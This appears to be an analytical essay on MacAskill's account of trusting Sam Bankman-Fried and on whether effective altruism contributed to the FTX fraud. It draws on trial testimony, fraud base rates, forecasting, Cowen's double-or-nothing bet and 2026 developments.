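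The larger problem is that FTX's success led MacAskill and many of Alameda's critics to stop worrying about whether its founder was honest. The critics had claimed that the firm would fail and that its founder was dishonest. The profits seemed to refute the first claim, but not the second, because misleading investors is dishonest even if they end up rich.

Some versions of the story overstate what the dispute was about. One commenter, drawing on a journalist's summary of Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, described it as an ethical fight over whether to tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million. One of the managers who had resigned checked the agenda for the confrontation, found no such item, and said it would be misleading to call this the team's central concern. The same manager also did not accept the description "benign management dispute".

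In 2018, nobody could have warned MacAskill about the theft of customers' deposits, because FTX did not yet exist. A former Alameda employee makes this point in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, and TIME reports that none of those who raised concerns warned of specific crimes. But MacAskill did not need to foresee a fraud to be careful about recommending Bankman-Fried. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" MacAskill has since explained that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a profitable investment and that he himself only wanted to let the two men talk. That explains the introduction, but the warnings were a reason not to vouch for Bankman-Fried so readily.

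### The halo effect

MacAskill says his mistake was mainly that he trusted Bankman-Fried too much. He blames a "crazy halo effect", the tendency to assume that someone who is good in one way is good in others. Before he began advising the Future Fund, he asked a successful crypto investor outside the movement about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." Bankman-Fried was also a vegan who drove a Toyota Corolla and promised to give away 99% of his wealth. MacAskill publicly praised the car as an honest signal of his plans to give.

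He admits he is too quick to assume that someone who seems to be on "the EA team" is honest. In September 2022 he learned from Lewis that Bankman-Fried was raising money from Saudi Arabia, which struck him as odd. He did ask Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud, said no. He had also asked Singh why people who planned to give their fortunes away lived in a luxury resort, and Singh blamed a shortage of suitable housing in the Bahamas.

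MacAskill still doubts that he missed any clear sign of fraud, and points out that Lewis had extensive access and saw none either. This is plausible, but MacAskill was checking FTX's honesty by asking the people who ran it. He found Singh thoughtful and kind, and says everyone else he has heard from did too. For that reason he now recommends relying less on impressions of character and more on how often fraud happens.

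He gave Clearer Thinking figures from an analysis by Ben West, a member of the movement. Between 1% and 2% of the companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator turn out to be fraudulent. Among billionaires who have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate at least half of one's wealth, about 10% have lost a civil or criminal case over a financial matter and 4% have spent at least a night in prison. MacAskill had expected much lower numbers, and the pledge figures suggest that a public promise to give money away is a poor guide to how someone made it.

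### What forecasters expected

Forecasters did not foresee the collapse either. In March 2022 users of Metaculus, a website that scores people on the accuracy of their predictions, put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds over the year at 1.3%. MacAskill thinks they would have given an even lower figure for a huge default caused by misconduct. The 1.3% estimate looks low, because it is about the same as West's fraud rate for ordinary startups, and FTX was a lightly regulated exchange in an industry with a poor reputation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, since the Metaculus estimate covers a single year and West's rate has no stated period.

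One commenter on MacAskill's post had been more worried. This person checked a log of old predictions and reported estimating the annual risk of customers losing funds at 10% in November 2021 and 5% in March 2022. The estimate fell partly because the venture firm Sequoia had invested and FTX had passed an audit. The commenter had predicted hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and lost some savings in the bankruptcy. If this forecast and the Metaculus one had been about exactly the same event, the collapse would have been about four times as likely under the 5% estimate as under Metaculus's 1.3%, which is modest evidence from a single case that the commenter's estimate was better.

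But a 5% annual risk that customers will lose their money, whatever the cause, is alarming for a charity that is lending the company its reputation. The same commenter had heard that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly to prop up the price of its own tokens. They recommended against further affiliation with Bankman-Fried and told one person about all of these concerns, but that person did not react strongly and later forgot most of them. The commenter thinks MacAskill may have heard little of this, partly because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. If so, his public enthusiasm also made him less likely to hear that it was misplaced.

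### Governance

MacAskill writes that better sharing of opinions about Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but that knowing how badly he ran the company would have helped much more. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. John J. Ray III, who took over after the bankruptcy, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported that month.

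MacAskill prefers this sort of evidence because it is easy to check. He argues that opinions about Bankman-Fried's character in 2021 would have been mixed, whereas whether a company has a working board is a matter of fact. The argument is persuasive, but it makes the failure harder to excuse, because someone advising a foundation on how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars could have asked who sat on the donor company's board. MacAskill presents FTX's poor governance as something people learned after the collapse, and a commenter asked whether anyone at the foundation had raised it in late 2021.

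He also no longer takes comfort from the venture capital firms' involvement. If a startup has a 60% chance of becoming worthless for ordinary reasons and a further 2% chance because of fraud, the extra 2% hardly matters to an investor, who loses the same stake either way. But a charity associated with the company suffers far more from fraud than from an honest failure, and it cannot rely on the investor to have checked for fraud.

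Greenberg objected that character matters too. He suggested that people with certain traits might be five or ten times as likely to commit fraud, and that the effects of character and incentives multiply. MacAskill largely agreed but doubted that anyone could measure character well enough to use it. Greenberg's model supports MacAskill's emphasis on governance, because it implies that strong oversight could keep even a dishonest founder in check. It also implies that warnings about a founder's honesty should have counted most at companies like FTX, which had almost no oversight. MacAskill extends his view to AI companies, where he thinks good oversight and incentives matter more than having "the good guys" in charge.

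The movement had governance problems of its own. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill had argued that it was in the "worst of both worlds", because many people took it for a centralised organisation although nobody ran it. One grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, supplied about 70% of the money for building the movement, and EV housed most of that work. But when something went wrong, often nobody was formally responsible for it, or for assigning responsibility. This helps explain how several people could have worries about Bankman-Fried without anyone collecting them.

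MacAskill leaned towards more decentralisation in 2023. He planned to leave the board of EV's British arm and to distance himself from the idea that he was "the face" of the movement. His own position had shown the danger of centralisation when FTX fell. He was the movement's best-known advocate, but his seat on EV's board and his role as an adviser to the Future Fund kept him from acting as one. He now wishes he had started building a larger board, and preparing to leave it, in 2017 or 2018.

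Separating these roles would have made the aftermath easier, but it would not have given anyone the job of assessing Bankman-Fried. In 2023, MacAskill's reasons to centralise included handling bad actors and deciding whether to associate with "a very public new donor". By April 2024 he had come to think that the Centre for Effective Altruism should take charge of managing the movement.

### How MacAskill now presents effective altruism

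MacAskill now rejects what he calls "EA exceptionalism". He writes that, without evidence to the contrary, people should assume effective altruists are about average for their demographic group in everything unrelated to the movement's ideas, including how likely they are to commit crimes. One commenter thought this was too generous, claiming that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history while making up about a millionth of the world's population. The comparison appears to rest on FTX alone, so it is little evidence about ordinary members.

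MacAskill also wants to present effective altruism "in the context of the whole of morality". In the past he stressed what was distinctive about it, and he worries that people took this for a complete account of how to live. He now prefers to begin with honesty, integrity, humility and cooperation, and then add that people should be far more benevolent and more committed to finding the truth than common sense requires.

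This describes his own views better than the old emphasis did. He told Greenberg that he once tried to work out his confidence in different moral theories and gave utilitarianism about 3%. He reserved a large share for the possibility that no moral view is correct, and another for views nobody has thought of yet. He split the rest evenly between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

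Such low confidence in utilitarianism strengthens the case for side constraints, but a large enough gain can still outweigh them. If the trader who is deciding whether to steal for charity raises their confidence in the rights view from 20% to 50%, the total for stealing falls from −12 to −45, given a gain of +10 and a penalty of −100. With a gain of +1,000 and the same penalty, the total is still +450. MacAskill seems to see that hedging is not enough, since he told Greenberg that the strongest argument is instead that if a calculation recommends a grave violation of common-sense morality, "almost certainly you have made a mistake". He makes the same practical claim in *What We Owe the Future*.

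MacAskill uses an analogy to give advice on everyday conduct. Suppose the speed limit is 30 mph and almost everyone drives at 35. Before FTX, he writes, it may have been fine for an effective altruist to drive at 35 too, but he thinks they should now drive at 30 because onlookers are more suspicious than they used to be.

A commenter answered that Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60 and that the people who noticed had failed to stop him. On this view, effective altruists should learn to hold their collaborators to 35, which takes courage, but they needn't become unusually law-abiding themselves. Another commenter replied that MacAskill was talking only about signalling trustworthiness. That reading fits his words, and the analogy is sensible advice about reputation. But it has little to do with what went wrong at FTX, where the danger came from one person whom others had reason to worry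 about.

### "Very consistent" and "an afterthought"

On Making Sense, MacAskill said that the fraud happened in spite of effective altruism, and that its leaders and communicators had been "very consistent on the idea that the ends do not justify the means". He was more self-critical in his Forum comments later that month, writing that he had treated the confusion of effective altruism with naive utilitarianism as other people's mistake, and his response to it as "an afterthought". He also used the word "afterthought" with Greenberg when describing a habit of explaining what was distinctive about the movement and then adding that, obviously, one shouldn't violate side constraints.

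Both statements can be true, since a speaker can repeat a caveat without ever giving it much weight. Greenberg's experience suggests that this is roughly what happened. The younger effective altruists he meets often seem "really gung ho on utilitarianism", while senior ones talk about moral uncertainty and side constraints. MacAskill agreed, and said that he and others had been trying to correct the impression for many years. Greenberg's observations suggest that they had not been very successful.

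"Very consistent" is still too strong, because MacAskill allowed exceptions when enough was at stake, both in his 2017 article with Benjamin Todd and in his 2019 working paper with Hilary Greaves.

In November 2022 MacAskill had blamed Bankman-Fried for not listening, but by April 2024 he accepted that he could have put the message better. More emphasis might have helped the young members Greenberg describes, but there is some evidence that it would have made no difference to Bankman-Fried. Before Bankman-Fried founded FTX, someone in a Facebook group shared an essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that even consequentialists should follow moral rules. By MacAskill's account, Bankman-Fried asked why anyone would bother to share something so obvious.

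## Why Bankman-Fried did it: MacAskill's explanation and the critics' from the 2023 trial to December 2026

### Hubris and a taste for risk

MacAskill's explanation of the fraud almost entirely leaves out moral philosophy. In November 2022, he wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* of his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". By April 2024, after reading much of the trial evidence, he thought Bankman-Fried's main failing was hubris.

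Harris offered MacAskill two other theories on Making Sense. The first was that Bankman-Fried had run a long con from the start, with effective altruism as his cover. The second was that his ethics and his approach to probability had led him to make one huge bet after another until he lost. MacAskill rejected both. He said that a long con could not explain why FTX sought regulation and press attention, and that the fraud made no sense as a calculated decision. He did think Bankman-Fried had an unusual tolerance for risk, but he saw it as a general attitude rather than the result of a calculation.

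MacAskill drew heavily on *Why They Do It*, a book by the Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes, who talked to dozens of convicted white-collar criminals. Soltes found that few of them had weighed the gains against the chance of prison. They acted on intuition, and their victims were too distant for the harm to feel real. In the Clearer Thinking interview, MacAskill drew the lesson that most fraudsters don't think of what they are doing as fraud, and are neither "bad apples" nor careful calculators.

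Some of the trial evidence fits this. FTX's software let Alameda withdraw unlimited funds from the exchange. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, agreed in his testimony that Alameda needed this to keep trading going when other traders held back, and Nishad Singh said he had at first thought the arrangement would help customers. People who set up such a loophole for an ordinary business reason could later take billions through it without deciding at any one moment to steal.

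### What Caroline Ellison described

The testimony of Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, is harder to reconcile with a gradual slide. Axios noted that she dated the use of customers' money to well before the crypto markets came under strain. She told the jury in October 2023 that Bankman-Fried went ahead with buying back Binance's stake in FTX in 2021 after she warned him that Alameda would have to borrow from FTX to pay for it.

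Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried asked her that year to model what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into venture investments and the market fell. She found that Alameda would be unable to repay its lenders without using customers' money, but he made the investments anyway. When lenders recalled their loans in June 2022, she prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet, and he chose one that hid how much the firm had borrowed from FTX.

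This looks much more like a calculated bet than MacAskill allows. Bankman-Fried had at least considered the downside, since he asked for a model of it, and he knew what the lenders would object to, since he picked the most flattering of seven balance sheets. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and had made a bad bet about getting caught. Neumeister reports that the appeals judges also stressed his concealment, describing how he falsified records while reassuring customers. MacAskill did tell his interviewers that he was not defending Bankman-Fried, and he accepted that FTX's false figures for its insurance fund looked like clear fraud.

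In a reply to Greenberg's Forum post *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (2024), Ryan Carey objected that Soltes may be right about the average fraudster, but people know a great deal about Bankman-Fried in particular. The other defendants said they had known that what they were doing was wrong. Carey agreed with MacAskill that Bankman-Fried probably did not calculate costs and benefits in detail, but thought that a lack of ordinary feeling for others explained the case better than a failure to recognise fraud.

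Other commenters doubted that MacAskill's categories exclude one another, since a person who can take billions from customers without seeing it as theft may be a bad apple for that very reason. MacAskill had cited Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history, to show that fraudsters are often successful and admired. One commenter thought Soltes's own account portrayed Madoff as a bad apple.

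The fraud could have been calculated even if a good calculator would have avoided it. One commenter imagined an exchange that secretly puts 40% of its customers' money into stocks and bonds. If these lose between a quarter and a half of their value, the exchange still holds 80% to 90% of what it owes, so it fails only if nearly everyone withdraws at once. Another commenter objected that runs on financial institutions are common, but became less sure after considering that customers who don't know about the gap have less reason to run. Bankman-Fried's fraud was much cruder, which helps MacAskill's case. But the example also suggests that an unscrupulous person who calculated well might choose a smaller fraud instead of none.

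### Rules against lying and stealing

Ellison gave the most direct evidence that ideas mattered. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work. She said he believed the only rule that counted was to do whatever would produce the most utility. Working with him, she said, had made her more willing to lie and steal over time, and when she joined Alameda she would not have believed she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders.

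Ellison was a cooperating witness who hoped for a lighter sentence, and she had reason to blame her boss's opinions for her own conduct. But other evidence supports her account of those opinions. Carey pointed to a passage from May 2012 in which Bankman-Fried, then a student, discussed stealing to give. Carey concluded that Bankman-Fried had been a fairly extreme utilitarian at the time, and thought it overwhelmingly likely that Bankman-Fried's attitude to side constraints had contributed to the fraud. The evidence on the other side is the Facebook comment that MacAskill remembers, in which Bankman-Fried treated the case for following moral rules as too obvious to need sharing.

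If Ellison is right, Bankman-Fried rejected the argument for firm rules that MacAskill and Chappell rely on. This fits MacAskill's complaint that Bankman-Fried had not listened. It also supports Karnofsky's worry that some utilitarians in the movement would conclude that their theory doesn't require honesty.

However, Bankman-Fried was already a utilitarian before he had lunch with MacAskill and came away with a career plan. His parents are law professors at Stanford, and a profile that the venture firm Sequoia published in 2022 described the family debating utilitarian ideas at the dinner table during his childhood.

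A listener to the Clearer Thinking episode asked why MacAskill, who thinks utilitarianism has about a 3% chance of being right, had not worried about Bankman-Fried's certainty that it was. The listener guessed that so many young effective altruists were enthusiastic utilitarians that Bankman-Fried did not stand out. If so, the movement made his certainty look normal, though it did not cause it.

### The double-or-nothing bet

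In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen described a hypothetical game to Bankman-Fried on his podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*. The player has a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried asked whether the two worlds would interact and how anyone could know the odds, but he was willing to play if the hypothetical was taken as given. Cowen asked whether he would end up destroying the world if he kept playing. Bankman-Fried replied that he would not necessarily do so, since he might end up with something enormously valuable.

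Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a player who cares only about expected value should always agree to another. But the world survives only if the player wins every round, and the chance of winning n rounds in a row is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if the player wins every round | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
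| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the player has almost certainly destroyed everything. A player who never stops is sure to destroy everything eventually. Gamblers limit this risk by staking only part of their money. At these odds, a gambler using the Kelly formula, which maximises long-run growth, would stake 2% of their money each round.

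Another reason most people would refuse the bet is that a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. Bankman-Fried thought this did not apply to altruists. The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026) quotes him on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2022, arguing that doing good has no decreasing returns because "More good is *more good*", and that one should therefore be "pretty aggressive". He was confusing good with money. Twice as much good may be twice as valuable, but a donor who funds the best projects first will do less good with the second billion than with the first, particularly if they already supply much of the money in a small field.

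The stake in Cowen's bet is the Earth, and none of Bankman-Fried's reservations was that its inhabitants had not agreed to play. Ellison described a similar remark, that Bankman-Fried would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world if the other outcome made it more than twice as good. Judge Kaplan mentioned it at the sentencing. Together, the remarks are good evidence that he would take extreme risks with what belonged to other people. They are weaker evidence about whether he would deceive those people first, because someone could repeatedly stake their own fortune at these odds without lying to anybody.

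MacAskill can fairly answer that effective altruism doesn't require anyone to take such bets. He and his co-authors had treated fanaticism as a problem. But Bankman-Fried merely applied the simple rule of maximising expected value without those reservations, and the movement had taught that rule to many people.

### The messages to Vox

A few days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had interviewed him that summer. She reminded him of his earlier statement that people should not do unethical things for the greater good. He replied that this was not really true, because people only pretend that reputation reflects reality. When she asked whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, he agreed that much of it had. He also described "this dumb game we woke westerners play", in which people say the right things so that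 everyone will like them.

Bankman-Fried later said he had been talking about corporate image-making, such as greenwashing, and not about his charitable aims. That could be true of his remark about the game, but it is less convincing for his answer about doing unethical things, because that was exactly what Piper had asked him about.

Critics often cite these messages alongside Ellison's testimony, though the two give different pictures of Bankman-Fried. Ellison described a sincere utilitarian who had thought about the rules and rejected them. In the messages, he comes across as a cynic who talked about ethics because it was good for his reputation. If Ellison was right, utilitarian ideas could have led him to commit fraud, but if he was a cynic, they would have been useful to him mainly as advertising. He may have been partly both, since a utilitarian who thinks rules matter only for appearances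 has a reason to pretend to follow them.

The exchange also partly supports MacAskill. Bankman-Fried told Piper that each individual decision had seemed fine and that he had not realised how large the total was until the end. Soltes might have used this as an example. But the claim was convenient for a man under investigation, and Ellison's spreadsheet contradicts it.

### Cause, excuse or prestige

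Critics who blame the philosophy make at least three accusations. The most serious is that its ideas led Bankman-Fried to commit his crimes. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* argues that longtermist arithmetic about extinction would justify almost any means. It acknowledges that some longtermists oppose extreme measures, but says their reasoning has "frighteningly few safeguards". This argument shows how someone could reason from the philosophy to the crime, but not that Bankman-Fried did. The appeals court found that he had spent customers' money on "real estate, political contributions, and investments". Nobody has produced a calculation in which he weighed the depositors' losses against future lives.

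Critics also charge that the philosophy gave him an excuse for what he already wanted to do. The philosopher Leif Wenar, writing in Wired in March 2024, called effective altruism the philosophy of Sam Bankman-Fried. Wenar wrote mainly about aid, arguing that donors who calculate benefits from a distance impose risks on poor people, seldom ask what harm they have done, and do not answer to those they affect. Bankman-Fried's customers were in a similar position, because he took risks with their money and they had no way to object.

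Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, extends the charge to the rich in general, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Bankman-Fried fits this poorly, since he held these views as a student, before he had any wealth to justify. The movement more plausibly gave him an excuse for the theft itself, because a person who thinks of every dollar as destined for charity will find it easier to see customers' deposits as money he could put to better use.

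The third charge concerns prestige and recruits. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, writes that "EA produced Sam Bankman-Fried". Torres begins with the lunch at which MacAskill recommended earning to give, which Torres regards as advice to forget one's integrity and work for what MacAskill himself called "immoral organizations". Torres then describes how MacAskill and others promoted Bankman-Fried as a man of modest habits while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse.

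Much of this charge is sound. Bankman-Fried might never have gone into finance without MacAskill's advice, and many of Alameda's first employees came from the movement. But Torres goes too far in writing that MacAskill and others "intentionally spread lies" about Bankman-Fried's lifestyle. MacAskill gave a misleading picture by praising the modest car when he knew about the luxury resort, but that does not prove he meant to deceive anyone. Torres also leaves out MacAskill and Todd's 2017 advice against most harmful jobs.

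The charges call for different remedies. If the problem was prestige, the movement needed to check its donors better but could have kept its philosophy. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, an anonymous Forum post drafted in November 2022 and published after the sentencing, takes a similar approach. It insists that the central issue was financial crime, not bankruptcy or risky bets, and asks how the movement might have contributed to it indirectly.

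### One fraud among the largest

The Forum commenter tried to settle the question with numbers, blaming a millionth of the world's population for over 10% of its largest frauds. Chance would not explain such a gap. If there were ten frauds this large and everyone were equally likely to commit one, the odds that any of them came from so small a group would be about 1 in 100,000.

But hardly anyone is in a position to steal $8 billion, so the fairer comparison is with people who control billions of dollars of other people's money. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 in every 1,000 of them are effective altruists. Effective altruists would then be expected to commit 0.03 of the ten frauds, and they committed one. With a single case, the usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. Their true rate of fraud could therefore be anywhere from slightly below average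 to more than 180 times the average, which is too wide a range to be useful.

The commenter also chose the group after seeing who the culprit was. Bankman-Fried was a vegan, an MIT physics graduate and a former Jane Street trader, and each of these groups is now also far overrepresented among the perpetrators of giant frauds. But comparing him only with other people who control billions hides one way the movement could have contributed, because earning to give encourages altruists to seek such positions. The number of frauds can't settle the matter, and the testimony about what Bankman-Fried believed is much better evidence.

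### The replies

MacAskill mainly replies that the fraud happened in spite of effective altruism and has not made him reconsider the movement's principles. He also denies that longtermism was responsible, arguing that someone could justify equally extreme behaviour by pointing to poverty or other present suffering. This is a good answer to critics who blame longtermism in particular, but a poor defence of effective altruism as a whole, since it implies that the danger lies in maximising for any sufficiently important cause.

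Harris compared rejecting effective altruism because of Bankman-Fried to rejecting vegetarianism because of Hitler's diet. The comparison works against the view that a bad follower is enough to refute an idea. But vegetarianism gave Hitler no reason to commit his crimes, whereas "do whatever produces the most good" can give someone a reason to steal if they believe stealing would produce the most good.

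Carey has used the name "risky beneficentrism" for a set of attitudes that puts doing good at the centre of life and accepts great risks for its sake. An explanation based on these attitudes seems closer to the evidence than MacAskill's or one that blames the philosophy alone. Hubris explains why Bankman-Fried trusted his own judgment, but many arrogant founders never use their customers' deposits. His contempt for moral rules, if Ellison reported it accurately, helps to explain why he used his customers' deposits.

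Peter Singer, who had defended effective altruists over the scandal in 2022, defended them again in October 2026, this time against political attacks. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he writes that effective altruists have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He does not mention FTX. His figures are a reason to think that the movement has done more good than harm, but they don't show whether it helped to bring about the fraud at FTX.

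### The argument in 2026

Those attacks began when the US defence department posted that its focus was "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The dispute was mostly about artificial intelligence, but it put the movement back in the news and gave critics a chance to bring up Bankman-Fried again.

In November, Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama, and Amazon released *The Boy Who Stole Billions?*, a three-part documentary that includes prison interviews with Bankman-Fried. According to The Ringer, both use effective altruism to try to explain FTX. One line in the drama is "going all in every time is the mathematically optimal strategy". That fairly summarizes Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen, but the scriptwriters invented the dialogue, so it is not evidence of his motives.

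Bankman-Fried himself says he is innocent, not that a good end justified what he did. He told Li (2026), in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*, that he would welcome a pardon from President Trump. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for one the same week he lost his appeal in June. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review both the conviction and the $11 billion forfeiture order. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he wants the justices to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a fraud trial.

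Bankman-Fried argues that FTX was solvent, meaning it had more assets than debts. The journalist Molly White notes that this definition of solvency is his own, though some of FTX's investments made large profits after the collapse and helped repay customers. If he believes this defence, he may have expected customers to get their money back and never thought he was sacrificing them for a greater good.
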